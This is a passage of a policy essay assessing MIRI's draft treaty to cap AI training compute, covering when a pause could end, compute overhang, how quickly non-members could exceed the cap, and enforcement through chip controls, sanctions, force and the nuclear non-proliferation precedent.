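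But Scher and colleagues also expect much harder problems to appear only in far more capable systems, when humanity could no longer recover from a mistake. If so, twenty years of success with the models of 2026 might be weak evidence about a superintelligence. Supporters of the cap should therefore want the technical body to grant exceptions for safety evaluations, perhaps for one closely watched training run every few years, although each run would bring back some of the risk they want to avoid. The research rules could also hinder safety work, because they would restrict new training methods even when those methods make models more honest.

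Critics sometimes hope that AI systems could do most of the alignment research themselves, in which case a short pause might be enough. OpenAI set up a team with this goal and later disbanded it, and it is a key focus of one of Anthropic's research teams. Scher and colleagues think this approach might work if companies were much more cautious than they are now. They worry that the first systems able to help may be too weak to solve the hard problems quickly, while stronger ones would be more dangerous to use. The systems would also have to be aligned enough to help, or people would have to get useful work out of misaligned ones. This seems a good argument against relying entirely on automation, but a weaker one against letting researchers use existing models as assistants, which the draft would mostly allow.

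### When the cap would end

The halt that Scher and colleagues propose would last "potentially decades". They leave the exact conditions for ending it open but suggest several:

- a strong field of alignment research that has solved problems successfully for years
- an established consensus that methods for aligning a superintelligence work
- strong controls against misuse and the spread of dangerous AI
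- a cautious AI project under global monitoring

World leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. Scher and colleagues think a pause of about five years could reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. They would rather prepare for a long halt that leaders could shorten than for a short one that proved too brief.

The condition about consensus could be very hard to meet. If the hardest problems appear only in systems that the cap forbids, a sceptic can always say that nobody has tested the methods on those systems. Adding conditions about unemployment would lengthen the halt further, for reasons that have little to do with takeover. An objector can fairly ask for a more definite test. For example, governments could agree on a list of problems that researchers must solve in existing models, and raise the limit by a fixed amount once independent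 teams confirm the solutions.

Bostrom fears that a temporary cap would become permanent without anybody deciding that it should. He compares this to a swimmer who has resolved to go into cold water but hesitates at the edge each day and thinks "not today". Even without such hesitation, the people in charge may always be fairly young and healthy, so that waiting another few decades suits them, and by then a new group will have its own reasons to wait. Bostrom thinks competition would normally prevent this, but a tightly enforced global cap would remove the competition.

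In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett gives the bans on human cloning and on editing the genes of future children as examples of bans that governments may never lift unless enforcement becomes impossible.

Other scientific bans have ended. In July 1974, Paul Berg and other biologists asked colleagues to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. At the Asilomar conference in February 1975, scientists agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to the estimated danger, and the American government issued guidelines in 1976. In October 2014, the government stopped funding experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more infectious or deadly. It lifted the pause in December 2017, after officials had written a procedure for reviewing each project. President Trump ordered a new pause on such research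 in May 2025.

The International Whaling Commission voted in 1982 to ban commercial whaling and promised to reassess the ban by 1990. In 1994 the Commission accepted a method, developed by its scientists, for calculating how many whales people could safely catch. The ban remains because changing it takes a three-quarters majority and many members now oppose commercial whaling altogether. Norway hunts whales under a formal objection to the ban, and Japan left the Commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling.

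In both of the cases that ended, the people deciding generally wanted the research to continue and needed only acceptable precautions. The whaling ban outlived its original purpose because a minority could block any change. MIRI's draft looks more like the whaling ban in this respect. Its Executive Council acts only by consensus, so either the United States or China could presumably block any change to the limit.

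If the cap expired after ten years unless both countries renewed it, neither could make it permanent alone. But either could end it alone by refusing to renew, and a country might refuse merely because it thought it would win the race that followed. Whether an expiry date is an improvement depends on whether ending the cap too early is worse than ending it too late, and an early end could be irreversible in a way that a late one isn't.

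### Whether the money would come back

*Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, posted on the forum LessWrong late in 2026, gives an economic reason to fear a permanent halt (wolajacy, 2026). It argues that AI progress comes from cheaper computing, which comes slowly over the long run, and from a huge growth in investment, which depends on momentum and the mood of the market. It argues that a pause would break this momentum and "probably equals an AI winter", a long period of little money and little progress. The essay considers never building superintelligence worse than even a moderate risk of extinction.

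Investment can collapse, and the rules in MIRI's draft would make a recovery slower than wolajacy expects. In wolajacy's essay, chips keep improving steadily, but the draft would restrict those improvements as well. Skilled researchers would retire or move to other fields, and fewer students would replace them.

Still, a collapse would more likely add years to the halt than make it permanent. At 2025 prices, a run of 10^27 FLOP costs about a billion dollars, which a single government could pay even in a very bad market. If superintelligence needed 10^29 FLOP, the run would cost about $100 billion, and investors might well refuse to fund it. But if progress again cut the cost threefold each year once the research restrictions ended, the run would cost a billion dollars after a little over four years. Companies could also keep earning money from existing models throughout the halt, so the industry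 would not have to start from nothing.

Katja Grace (2026) argued in *Live disagreements with people around me*, published three weeks before wolajacy's essay, that there is little risk of AI development not restarting for an extremely long time. She compares people who worry about this to someone on fire who won't let anyone put the fire out, in case they can never get warm again. She thinks future people probably won't forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters believe, and that too much regulation would do far less harm than too little.

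Grace's argument is a good answer to the idea that humanity would lose interest. It is less convincing against a ban that people want to lift but can't, as with the whaling scientists' method. It also doesn't help a seventy-year-old, for whom a thirty-year halt is effectively permanent. But for people who care mainly about humanity's survival, even a century's delay is a small loss compared with a premature launch that kills everyone, so they can accept some risk of the halt becoming permanent.

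### Overhang

If a pause ends, progress might resume too abruptly. Unused hardware and methods, known as overhang, build up while training is on hold. When the limit is lifted, developers can use all of it at once, skipping the weaker systems that people might have learned from. Bostrom lists this among the ways a pause could leave people worse off than steady progress.

The table shows how much more effective a training run of the same cost would be after pauses of different lengths. The middle column assumes that methods improve threefold a year and that the price of computing halves every two years. The last column assumes that restrictions limit improvement in methods to 20% a year and stop progress in chips.

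| Length of pause | No limits on research or chips | Limits on both |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4 times | 1.2 times |
| 2 years | 18 times | 1.4 times |
| 5 years | About 1,400 times | 2.5 times |
| 10 years | About 1.9 million times | 6 times |

This is the strongest argument for a short pause, since little overhang builds up in a year or two even without restrictions. By these numbers, a ten-year training cap on its own would be reckless, which is one reason MIRI combines it with rules on research and chip production. The middle column probably overstates the problem, because researchers discover many better methods by trying them in large training runs, which the cap would forbid. The figures in the last column hold only if governments enforce the research rules well for a decade.

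The fear of an overhang is also in tension with the fear of an AI winter. A large overhang requires people to keep improving chips and methods throughout the pause, and investors to return as soon as it ends. If wolajacy is right that the money would leave for good, the jump after the pause would be much smaller. A critic can worry about both outcomes, since nobody knows which would happen, but shouldn't count the full harm of both against the same pause.

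In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a different way to limit the overhang. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained it in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. For about ten years, manufacturers would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and instead make chips that run existing models efficiently but lack operations needed for training. People could then use AI much more widely than under MIRI's limits on chip production, and the new chips would add almost nothing to the stock available for training when the pause ended. Factories would need time to switch back, which would give some warning before anyone could train on a much larger scale. Better methods would still accumulate unless governments also restricted research, and the chips that can already train models would remain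 a problem until they wore out or somebody removed them.

Governments could reduce the danger further by lifting the cap in stages. Even after ten years without restrictions on research or chips, raising the allowed effective scale tenfold a year would spread the 1.9 million-fold jump over more than six years, leaving time to study each new generation of models. The legal limit in FLOP would have to rise more slowly than effective scale, or even fall at first, because methods would have improved so much. Lifting the cap in stages would work only if inspectors still controlled the chips at the end. If the agreement collapsed because a member walked out, developers could use the whole overhang at once, so a long cap needs reliable enforcement most in its final years.

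## Estimating who outside the agreement could pass the cap, and how soon

Several Chinese companies have already trained models above 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training used 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3.2, 4.4 × 10^24 for Z.ai's GLM-4.7 and 5.8 × 10^24 for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, or four to six times the Strict Threshold. If China stayed outside an agreement, its companies could pass the cap on the first day by continuing to train models of this size. It is harder to estimate how soon an outsider could match the strongest models that members had built before they stopped, and harder still to estimate how soon it could build a system able to take over.

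### What an outsider would need

An outsider would need chips, electricity, skilled people and knowledge of the methods. The first row of this table gives MIRI's figures for 16 H100s, and the other rows scale them up.

| H100 chips | Price of the chips | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | $500,000 | 730 days | 200 years |
| 1,000 | $31 million | 12 days | 3.2 years |
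| 10,000 | $310 million | 28 hours | 117 days |
| 100,000 | $3.1 billion | 3 hours | 12 days |

The times are for chips running at full capacity. Real training runs often use half of that capacity or less, and would then take at least twice as long.

Renting chips for 10^24 FLOP costs about a million dollars, but that covers only the final training run. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), AI companies use most of their computing power for experiments. Even MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), two Chinese companies with far less computing power than the American leaders, use much more of it for experiments than for final runs. A developer who only wanted to repeat a published recipe could run fewer experiments.

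An H100, including its share of the power for the server and cooling, draws around 1.4 kilowatts, slightly more than an average American home. A thousand of them use as much electricity as a large village, and a hundred thousand as much as a city.

Skilled people are scarcer than electricity. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to the research their draft agreement restricts. Most of the best-paid researchers work in America, where OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for the cost of living. If a cap ended much of their work, some of them would presumably consider jobs elsewhere.

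The methods are easier to get. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, explains that most Chinese AI companies publish their models' code and parameters. Other developers had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models by March 2026. Kimi K2.5, which was trained at nearly six times the cap, is also free to download, so an outsider could start with it without doing a large training run of its own.

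Followers can also work out unpublished methods. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other developers produced similar models within months, sometimes using several times less computation.

### Where the chips are

In May 2026, the world had AI chips equal in rated speed to about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, which leaves 18% for everyone else. If the same shares apply to the whole stock, China has about 2 million H100-equivalents and the rest of the world about 3.6 million. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about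 Europe's future in AI, puts Europe's share at 5%, or about 1 million H100-equivalents.

These shares are approximate. In May 2025, Epoch AI estimated China's share at 15%, counting only large clusters of chips. Smuggling adds more uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total computing power.

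The figures also show where the chips are, but their owners may be based in another country. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. They presumably own some of the 3.6 million chips in other countries, and the American government could probably make them obey a cap there too.

An outsider who wanted new chips would have few suppliers. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. China's Huawei is the main producer outside the supply chain that the United States and its allies control. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 H100s, compared with 23 million for Nvidia's output. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the American think tank the Council on Foreign Relations,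 also estimates that Huawei will produce about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027, on assumptions that favour Huawei.

Huawei still relies partly on foreign parts to make AI chips. Its best chip of 2025 contained processors made by TSMC and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will use up its stock of such parts in 2026. If Huawei then had to rely entirely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that leading AI chips need, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028.

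A small share of Nvidia's output is still a lot of chips. If all of Huawei's 2026 chips could work together at full capacity, they would reach 10^26 FLOP in under a day and a half. But many owners will split the chips, and half are a version with slower memory that Huawei designed for running models. Huawei's large data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2, but that would still be plenty for a run of 10^24 FLOP. The shortage of chips therefore does almost nothing to stop Chinese companies from passing the cap, though it limits how far beyond it they can go.

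### If only the United States stops

Evidence from 2026 is mostly consistent with Scher and colleagues' estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. According to Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests of ability, Chinese models have been seven months behind the American frontier on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

The lag is similar for open-weight models, and many of the strongest ones are Chinese. Since January 2026, open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed models. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 on the index in April, a level that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier.

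The gap may be a little longer on hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, puts two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, four to seven months behind the frontier. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on a separate index of hacking ability.

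Test scores may make the followers look closer to the leaders than they are. *Keeping up with the GPTs* warns that models trained on a stronger model's answers may do well on particular tests but worse in general. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post that compares public tests with private ones, finds that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Doubling the four-month average would give eight months. But Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the same coding tasks that customers pay Anthropic for, which would be hard to explain if the models were only good at tests.

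*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, distinguishes backward-looking from forward-looking measures of the gap between leaders and followers. Most published figures are backward-looking and give the time since the leaders were where the followers are now. Judging a cap requires the forward-looking measure, which is how long the followers will take to reach where the leaders are now. The two are equal only if both sides keep moving at a steady pace. Half a year to a year seems a fair estimate of the backward-looking gap, and the 2026 figures give little reason to expect a longer one.

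The time before someone outside the agreement passes the cap could be much shorter if American companies moved. The estimates assume that the leaders stop and their rivals have to catch up by themselves. If a leading company took its researchers and its trained models to a country without a cap, that country would be at the frontier immediately. The company would still need somewhere to train the next model, and large data centres usually take years to build, but it might rent existing ones.

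A developer can use chips in another country without moving there. According to Epoch AI, American export rules generally allow Chinese customers to rent computing power abroad, with some restrictions on who they are and what they use it for. An American cap would have to cover both chips on American soil and American companies wherever they train. Otherwise it would miss either a foreign company renting chips in Texas or an American company training in the Gulf. Even then, a company that gave up its American business altogether might be out of reach.

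### If China joins too

Scher and colleagues estimated a couple of years for this case by comparing countries on the test scores of their best models, which is rather weak evidence for such an important number.

The Institute of Foundation Models in the United Arab Emirates may already be less than two years behind the leaders. David Bellamy told NPR that it was about six months behind, and if he was right, the two-year estimate is about four times too long. But he was judging his own institute's model while arguing against a freeze, so an independent test would be better evidence.

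Other possible followers include Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada. Mistral has hired researchers from OpenAI, although *Keeping up with the GPTs* counts it among companies with relatively little computing power. *Stack battles* (2026), from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, considers Europe unlikely to catch up in hardware or software. The blogger scaling01 thinks Europe has the money and talent but has shown no meaningful interest in competing.

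Other countries might put more effort into building advanced models if the United States and China stopped, so their past effort is a poor guide to what they would do. A European government now has little reason to spend billions on a model that an American company will beat within months. If nobody else could lawfully build a better one, the same model might be the best in the world for years.

Enough chips exist outside the United States and China for a large training run. Ten thousand H100s, less than 0.3% of those chips, could reach 10^26 FLOP in 117 days. With 100,000, or under 3%, an outsider could match Grok 4's training compute in 58 days. These would cost $3.1 billion, which a rich state could afford. Gathering them in one place would be harder, because their current owners are using them and members of the agreement would control nearly all new supply.

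An outsider could also need far less than that. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 about six months after Grok 4 with roughly a ninetieth of the computation, yet Epoch AI's index puts it slightly higher (148.2 against 147.4). The computation figure for Grok 4 is speculative, and Epoch AI thinks the model was probably inefficient for its size. But the comparison suggests that a competent follower could match the frontier models of mid-2025 with a final training run costing perhaps six million dollars.

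However, outsiders would lose their best source of free models when the Chinese companies stopped releasing them. They could keep using the ones already published, but nobody would supply a better one every few months. Two years still seems a reasonable estimate of how long outsiders would take to match the strongest American models of late 2026, and one year would not be very surprising.

### If nearly everyone joins

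Scher and colleagues don't estimate how many years outsiders would take to pass a cap that almost every state has joined. They think a coalition led by a worried United States and China could either bring the remaining developers into the agreement or hold them back well enough. Those left outside would be a few small states, firms that had moved to them, and secret projects inside member states.

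A small state outside the agreement could reach 10^26 FLOP in 58 days with 20,000 H100-equivalents, one thousandth of the world's stock. It would also need people who could use the chips. Its stock would shrink as chips wore out, because replacements would be hard to get. TSMC's chips, Korean memory and even Huawei's chips would all come from places inside the agreement or under strong pressure to follow it.

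Scher and colleagues count secret state projects among the main threats to their agreement. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could do about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, which is thirty times the Strict Threshold, somewhat more than was used to train GPT-4, and about a sixteenth of what was used to train Grok 4. The people running it couldn't recruit openly or publish their results, and they would probably learn more slowly than a company with thousands of staff and millions of users. Some government could probably pass the cap in secret, but it is much less certain that it could pass the frontier that way.

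A member could also leave the agreement. If China used a tenth of its present chips, or 200,000 H100-equivalents, at half capacity, it could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in 117 days. The United States has roughly seven times as many chips, so its government could do the same in about 16 days with a tenth of them. Scher and colleagues accept this risk because they want people to be able to keep using existing models, which requires chips. They write that if the members destroyed their AI chips and the factories that make them, a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild.

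### Why a low cap is easier to break

Many more organizations can afford to exceed a low cap than a high one. Only a few companies and governments could spend the billion dollars needed to go beyond 10^27 FLOP, but most research universities and many companies could spend the million needed for 10^24.

A training run at the lower limit is also harder to notice. MIRI accepts that 100,000 chips working on a 10^26 FLOP run would be far more visible than 1,000 chips working on a 10^24 FLOP run, and that inspectors probably couldn't reliably find every group of 16 chips. It gave this problem little weight when it chose the limit. However, it thinks somebody might notice 16 chips training for two years, because no training run has ever lasted that long.

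Algorithmic progress makes detection harder every year. At MIRI's threefold rate, the number of chips that inspectors have to look for falls to a third each year. Sixteen H100s would become about five after one year and a single chip after two and a half. The next table shows how many years of algorithmic progress it would take for a run of exactly 10^24 FLOP to match some larger runs made with present methods. The last column uses a sixfold rate, in case recent progress has been faster. The 20% rate is for the case where the research rules work well.

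| Run to be equalled | Methods improve 20% a year | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, 5.8 × 10^24 | 9.6 years | 1.6 years | 1 year |
| 10^26 | 25 years | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |
| Grok 4, 5 × 10^26 | 34 years | 5.7 years | 3.5 years |

Sixteen H100s, which cost about half a million dollars, can do about 5 × 10^23 FLOP in a year. If training efficiency triples each year, then after 4.2 years that much compute could train a model that would take 5 × 10^25 FLOP today. That is close to the 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP that Epoch AI tentatively estimates for GPT-5, so the chips could then produce something like the frontier model of August 2025.

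The research rules would not bind outsiders, so the 20% column is too optimistic about them. The threefold rate is probably too fast, because it comes from years when the whole industry worked on the problem and published many of its results. If most researchers in America and China stopped, a few outsiders could hardly keep up the same pace. Nobody has measured how fast they could progress alone, and that rate determines whether the cap holds for about four years or for twenty.

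Most violations of a low cap would be less dangerous than violations of a high one. A university that secretly trained a model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP would violate a low cap, but its model would probably be weaker than ones anyone can already download. Reaching 10^27 FLOP with today's methods would take the same money, chips and electricity under either cap. A developer attempting it might be easier to catch under the low cap, because no lawful developer would be training on a similar scale. Under a cap of 10^27, many companies could lawfully train on clusters of 100,000 chips, and one of them could pass the limit by continuing for a few more weeks.

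So a low cap would be broken more often, mostly by small amounts, and the small violations would become more serious as methods improved.

### From the old frontier to a dangerous system

An outsider that caught up with the members' last models would be dangerous only if those models were already close to being dangerous. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how long it would take to get from current frontier models to superintelligence.

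Followers may also slow down once they catch up. *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes three ways to make up for a shortage of computing power: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, and training on answers from the leaders' models. Training on those answers probably saves the most, and may cut the computation needed several-fold. But only inventing better methods can put a follower ahead, and companies with more chips are usually better at that because they can run more experiments. OpenAI and Google, for instance, developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models.

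China's average lag of seven months suggests how long its companies would need to reach the frontier as it stood when the cap began. Their progress could be slower after that, because outsiders could copy the members' old models but would have no newer ones to copy.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that superintelligence takes 10^28 FLOP with present methods. An outsider with 100,000 H100s can do about 8.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, which is almost 12 times too little. If methods improved threefold a year, the outsider would close that gap in 2.2 years. If outsiders could improve them by only 50% a year, it would take about six years. Without a cap, and with methods improving threefold a year, a leading company with a million H100s could start a large enough training run in less than two months and finish it 100 days later. Even if one capable outsider ignored the cap, it would still delay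 superintelligence by between two and six years.

Critics can reasonably answer that the outsider could buy more chips during those years and use its models for AI research. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought the gains from using models this way were perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected them to grow within a few years. An outsider that had matched the members' last models could run thousands of copies on chips it already owned, and no rules would restrict its research.

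The time gained also depends on the guess that superintelligence would take 10^28 FLOP to train. If it took only 10^27, the outsider's 100 days of training would come within 15% of that amount at the start, and the members' restraint would have gained less than two months.

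## Judging whether members could hold outsiders back

A cap would gain more time if its members could slow outsiders down. Under MIRI's draft, members would first try to make joining attractive, then deny chips to anyone who stayed out, then impose sanctions, and as a last resort sabotage or destroy a dangerous project.

### Reasons to join

The main reward for joining is permission to own large numbers of AI chips. Under Article I, only members, who accept supervision, may have risky AI hardware and the factories that make it, and "Non-Parties are denied such access for the safety of the Parties". Scher and colleagues would also offer members security and access to computing for permitted uses.

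The offer works only if outsiders can't get the same things anyway, and the draft leaves them a fair amount of access. A company in a non-signatory country could still rent chips in a member country, where inspectors would check that it wasn't doing forbidden training, and people in non-signatory countries could keep using the members' chatbots. Scher and colleagues mention that members could cut off both services. Countries would then lose much more by staying out, but their hospitals and schools would also lose these services because of their government's decision.

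A government that wants superintelligence for itself will refuse whatever the members offer. After meeting Xi Jinping in November 2026, President Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", as Frudd (2026) reported in *Bessent*. His administration uses "SI", short for super intelligence, to mean AI in general. A leader who thinks this way has little reason to give up the race for supervised chips.

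A government could also join, build a chip industry with the members' help, and then leave. The draft guards against this by requiring the whole Executive Council to approve each transfer of chip-making equipment, even between members.

A refusal to sign would be obvious, but members should also watch for a state that insists on making its own chips when it could buy supervised ones. China already shows a mild version of this. The best Nvidia chip that Chinese companies can buy under American export licences is the H200. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has noticed "a paucity of orders" for it while the companies build their own supply. He thinks they are many years behind. Their reasons may be purely commercial, but the same behaviour by a non-signatory would be a bad sign.

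Rival alliances could also weaken the offer. *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'*, an editorial in Hong Kong's The Standard, describes two. Pax Silica, led by the United States, has 26 signatories and aims to secure AI supply chains. China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization has 37 members, mostly poorer countries. The two powers could use these groups to recruit other states if both supported a cap, but if only one did, a reluctant state could turn to the other power for chips and protection.

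### Denying chips to those who stay out

Article VI covers sales of AI chips and the equipment for making them. Any sale to "non-Party States or entities outside a Party State has a presumption of denial". Sales of other advanced chips would also need authorization.

Holding outsiders back requires control of a few suppliers. The main ones are TSMC, the makers of high-bandwidth memory, and ASML, a Dutch company that is the only maker of the lithography machines used for the most advanced chips. TSMC is in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory and which probably couldn't sign a treaty as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's position under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan isn't a party to that treaty, but it considers itself bound by it and admits inspectors through an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

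Outsiders can get around export controls by smuggling chips, renting them abroad, or making their own. Members would notice smuggling if chips sold by a factory never appeared in any declared data centre, or if chips kept turning up on a black market. Renting is easier to overlook. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department moved to restrict remote access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, about four years after its first broad controls on selling such chips to China.

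Even perfect export controls wouldn't stop an outsider from improving. Suppose a non-signatory has 100,000 H100s, can't replace any, and loses a fifth of them each year. After three years it has about 51,000. If its training methods improve by 50% a year, those chips can do as much as 173,000 could at the start. Its effective computing power shrinks only if its methods improve by less than 25% a year. Export controls therefore delay an outsider with good researchers, but may not hold it back for decades.

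### Sanctions

If the Executive Council finds a violation, Article XI lets it demand more monitoring, make the offender give up hardware, or call for sanctions. Under Article XII, which covers measures against both members and non-members, trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council are expected to come before any use of force, except in an emergency.

Sanctions work on targets that need the members' money, goods or visas. A company that had moved to a small state to escape the cap would need all of these, so it would be quite vulnerable. A government willing to accept poverty would be much less vulnerable. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the nuclear treaty and built bombs despite sanctions. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, but only in 2015, almost nine years after the Security Council first imposed sanctions.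 A well-equipped outsider could finish a frontier-scale training run in about two months, so sanctions would have to work mainly as a threat made in advance. Members would know that the threat had failed if the state kept adding chips and electricity while its economy suffered.

The United States and China could also protect themselves, because the Council acts by consensus and either could block a finding that it had broken the rules. The draft provides for challenge inspections of suspected sites at 24 hours' notice, but these need consensus too. Scher and colleagues rely on each power to watch the other with its own intelligence services. If one caught the other cheating, it could complain, threaten to leave, or act alone.

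A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters. A powerful state could refuse. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters, or chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. These would work faster than sanctions, but somebody would first have to invent secure versions, and both governments would have to trust that nobody else could use them.

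### Stopping a project by force

Under Article XII, a member with credible evidence that anyone is developing superintelligence "may undertake Protective Actions that are necessary and proportionate to prevent such activities". These can include cyberattacks, seizing chips, and "military actions to disable or destroy AI hardware". The member must publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping, and it may not annex territory or try to change the government. The Council reviews the action afterwards, so the member needs no prior permission.

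An attacker has to know where the project is and reach it before training ends. Most data centres stand above ground and stop when they lose power, so they are easier targets than a uranium plant inside a mountain. But once training ends, the owner can copy the model's files to another country, so destroying the data centre would achieve much less.

The Iranian case suggests that force can delay a determined state without stopping it. In 2010, Stuxnet, a program reportedly created by the United States and Israel, destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges. In June 2025, both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites. The failure was visible because Iran rebuilt, but an AI project that survived an attack might move to smaller sites without showing any sign.

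Threats of force are also least believable against the states with the most chips. Members could probably disable a data centre in a small country, but they would be very unlikely to bomb one in Russia. If either China or the United States stayed out or left, the cap would have no credible last resort, because nobody could safely attack either country.

### Which checks are ready

All these measures depend on knowing where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten compared the checks in eight proposals and asked which would still work as dangerous training came to need fewer chips.

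They judge that governments could already control chips in known data centres, since inspectors could rerun declared work to check it and switch off any site they doubted. Governments could also track new chips, because so few factories make them, and in the worst case could halt production. These conclusions cover only technical feasibility, not law, commerce or national sovereignty. Secure monitoring devices inside chips would be more convenient, but Scher and colleagues expect them to take another two to five years, so people would have to be on site at first.

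The main weakness in members' ability to hold outsiders back is that outsiders could hide chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can find most sites with 10,000 H100s or more, because such sites use about 10 megawatts or more and need unusually large cooling equipment for their size. One program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below. For each size of site, the table lists the visible signs, the training time at full capacity, and the date by which Scher and colleagues want members to have found sites above that size.

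| H100 chips at the site | What shows from outside | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP | Deadline for members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | Chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket | 12 days | 3.2 years | Day 10 |
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 117 days | 32 years | Day 100 |

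The deadlines look optimistic compared with the visible signs, but they depend on governments being able to search their own countries, where police can demand sales records, question technicians and enter buildings. In a country that hasn't signed, members would have to rely on satellites, spies, defectors and old records of what they had sold there.

Records of who owns AI chips would help members judge whether they could hold outsiders back. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work could reduce the number unaccounted for to about a million. A million chips in one place would need about as much power as the largest AI data centre now operating, and nobody could hide a site that size. But a state that tried hard might still conceal a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

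A non-signatory has promised nothing, so it may not bother to hide its project. Members would then know where the project was and would have to decide what to do about it. Koopmanschap and Barten leave out that decision, along with the question of how the United States and China would check each other. The tools are therefore more developed for cooperative members than for the cases that worry critics most.

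### The nuclear precedent

Like the draft, the Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts a technology that needs rare equipment, uses inspectors to check civilian sites, and offers help with permitted uses. The Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* uses the treaty's record as the main argument against a similar treaty for AI. Five countries were recognised nuclear states when the treaty began, four more have acquired the bomb since, and South Korea and Japan may follow.

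The count is slightly off because Israel probably had its first bombs before the treaty took effect in 1970. It also leaves out South Africa, which secretly built six bombs and dismantled them before joining the treaty in 1991.

Defenders of the treaty reply that people had expected far worse. In March 1963, when there were four nuclear powers, President Kennedy said he feared there would be 10 by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. There are nine today. Kennedy was arguing for a nuclear test ban at the time, so he had a reason to stress the danger. But his fear wasn't absurd, since many industrial countries could have built a bomb and didn't.

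Four states have acquired nuclear weapons in the 56 years since 1970, an average of one every 14 years. The higher number Kennedy feared for 1975 implied about one a year. If his forecast was realistic, the rate was cut more than tenfold, which is a great success in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons but might not be enough for superintelligence. If violations of a training cap came at random at the same average rate as new nuclear states, a ten-year cap would have about an even chance of passing without one, and a thirty-year cap about a 12% chance.

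These odds are only an illustration. A violation of a low cap may produce a harmless model, and members who feared extinction would presumably try harder than they did against Pakistan. But the odds show why both sides can cite the same history. Critics cite the four states that built nuclear weapons anyway as evidence that determined states can break out, while defenders cite the dozen that were expected to build them and didn't as evidence that most states can be held back. The four exceptions matter more here because a single success would be enough to cause the disaster.

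The Free Beacon also credits American power more than the treaty with limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. It says most American allies went without nuclear weapons because they expected the United States to defend them, and that Israel built the bomb when it was unsure of American support. If so, members of an AI agreement should put more effort into guarantees than into legal wording. A promise of military defence would reassure a state that fears invasion but would do little for one that fears poverty or wants to lead.

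A cap has one advantage over the nuclear treaty. Under that treaty, most countries agree to go without a weapon that five others keep, and states have built bombs mainly because an enemy had one. Under the draft, nobody may build a superintelligence, so a state that joins doesn't have to live beside a neighbour that lawfully owns one, though it does have to believe that no neighbour is building one secretly.

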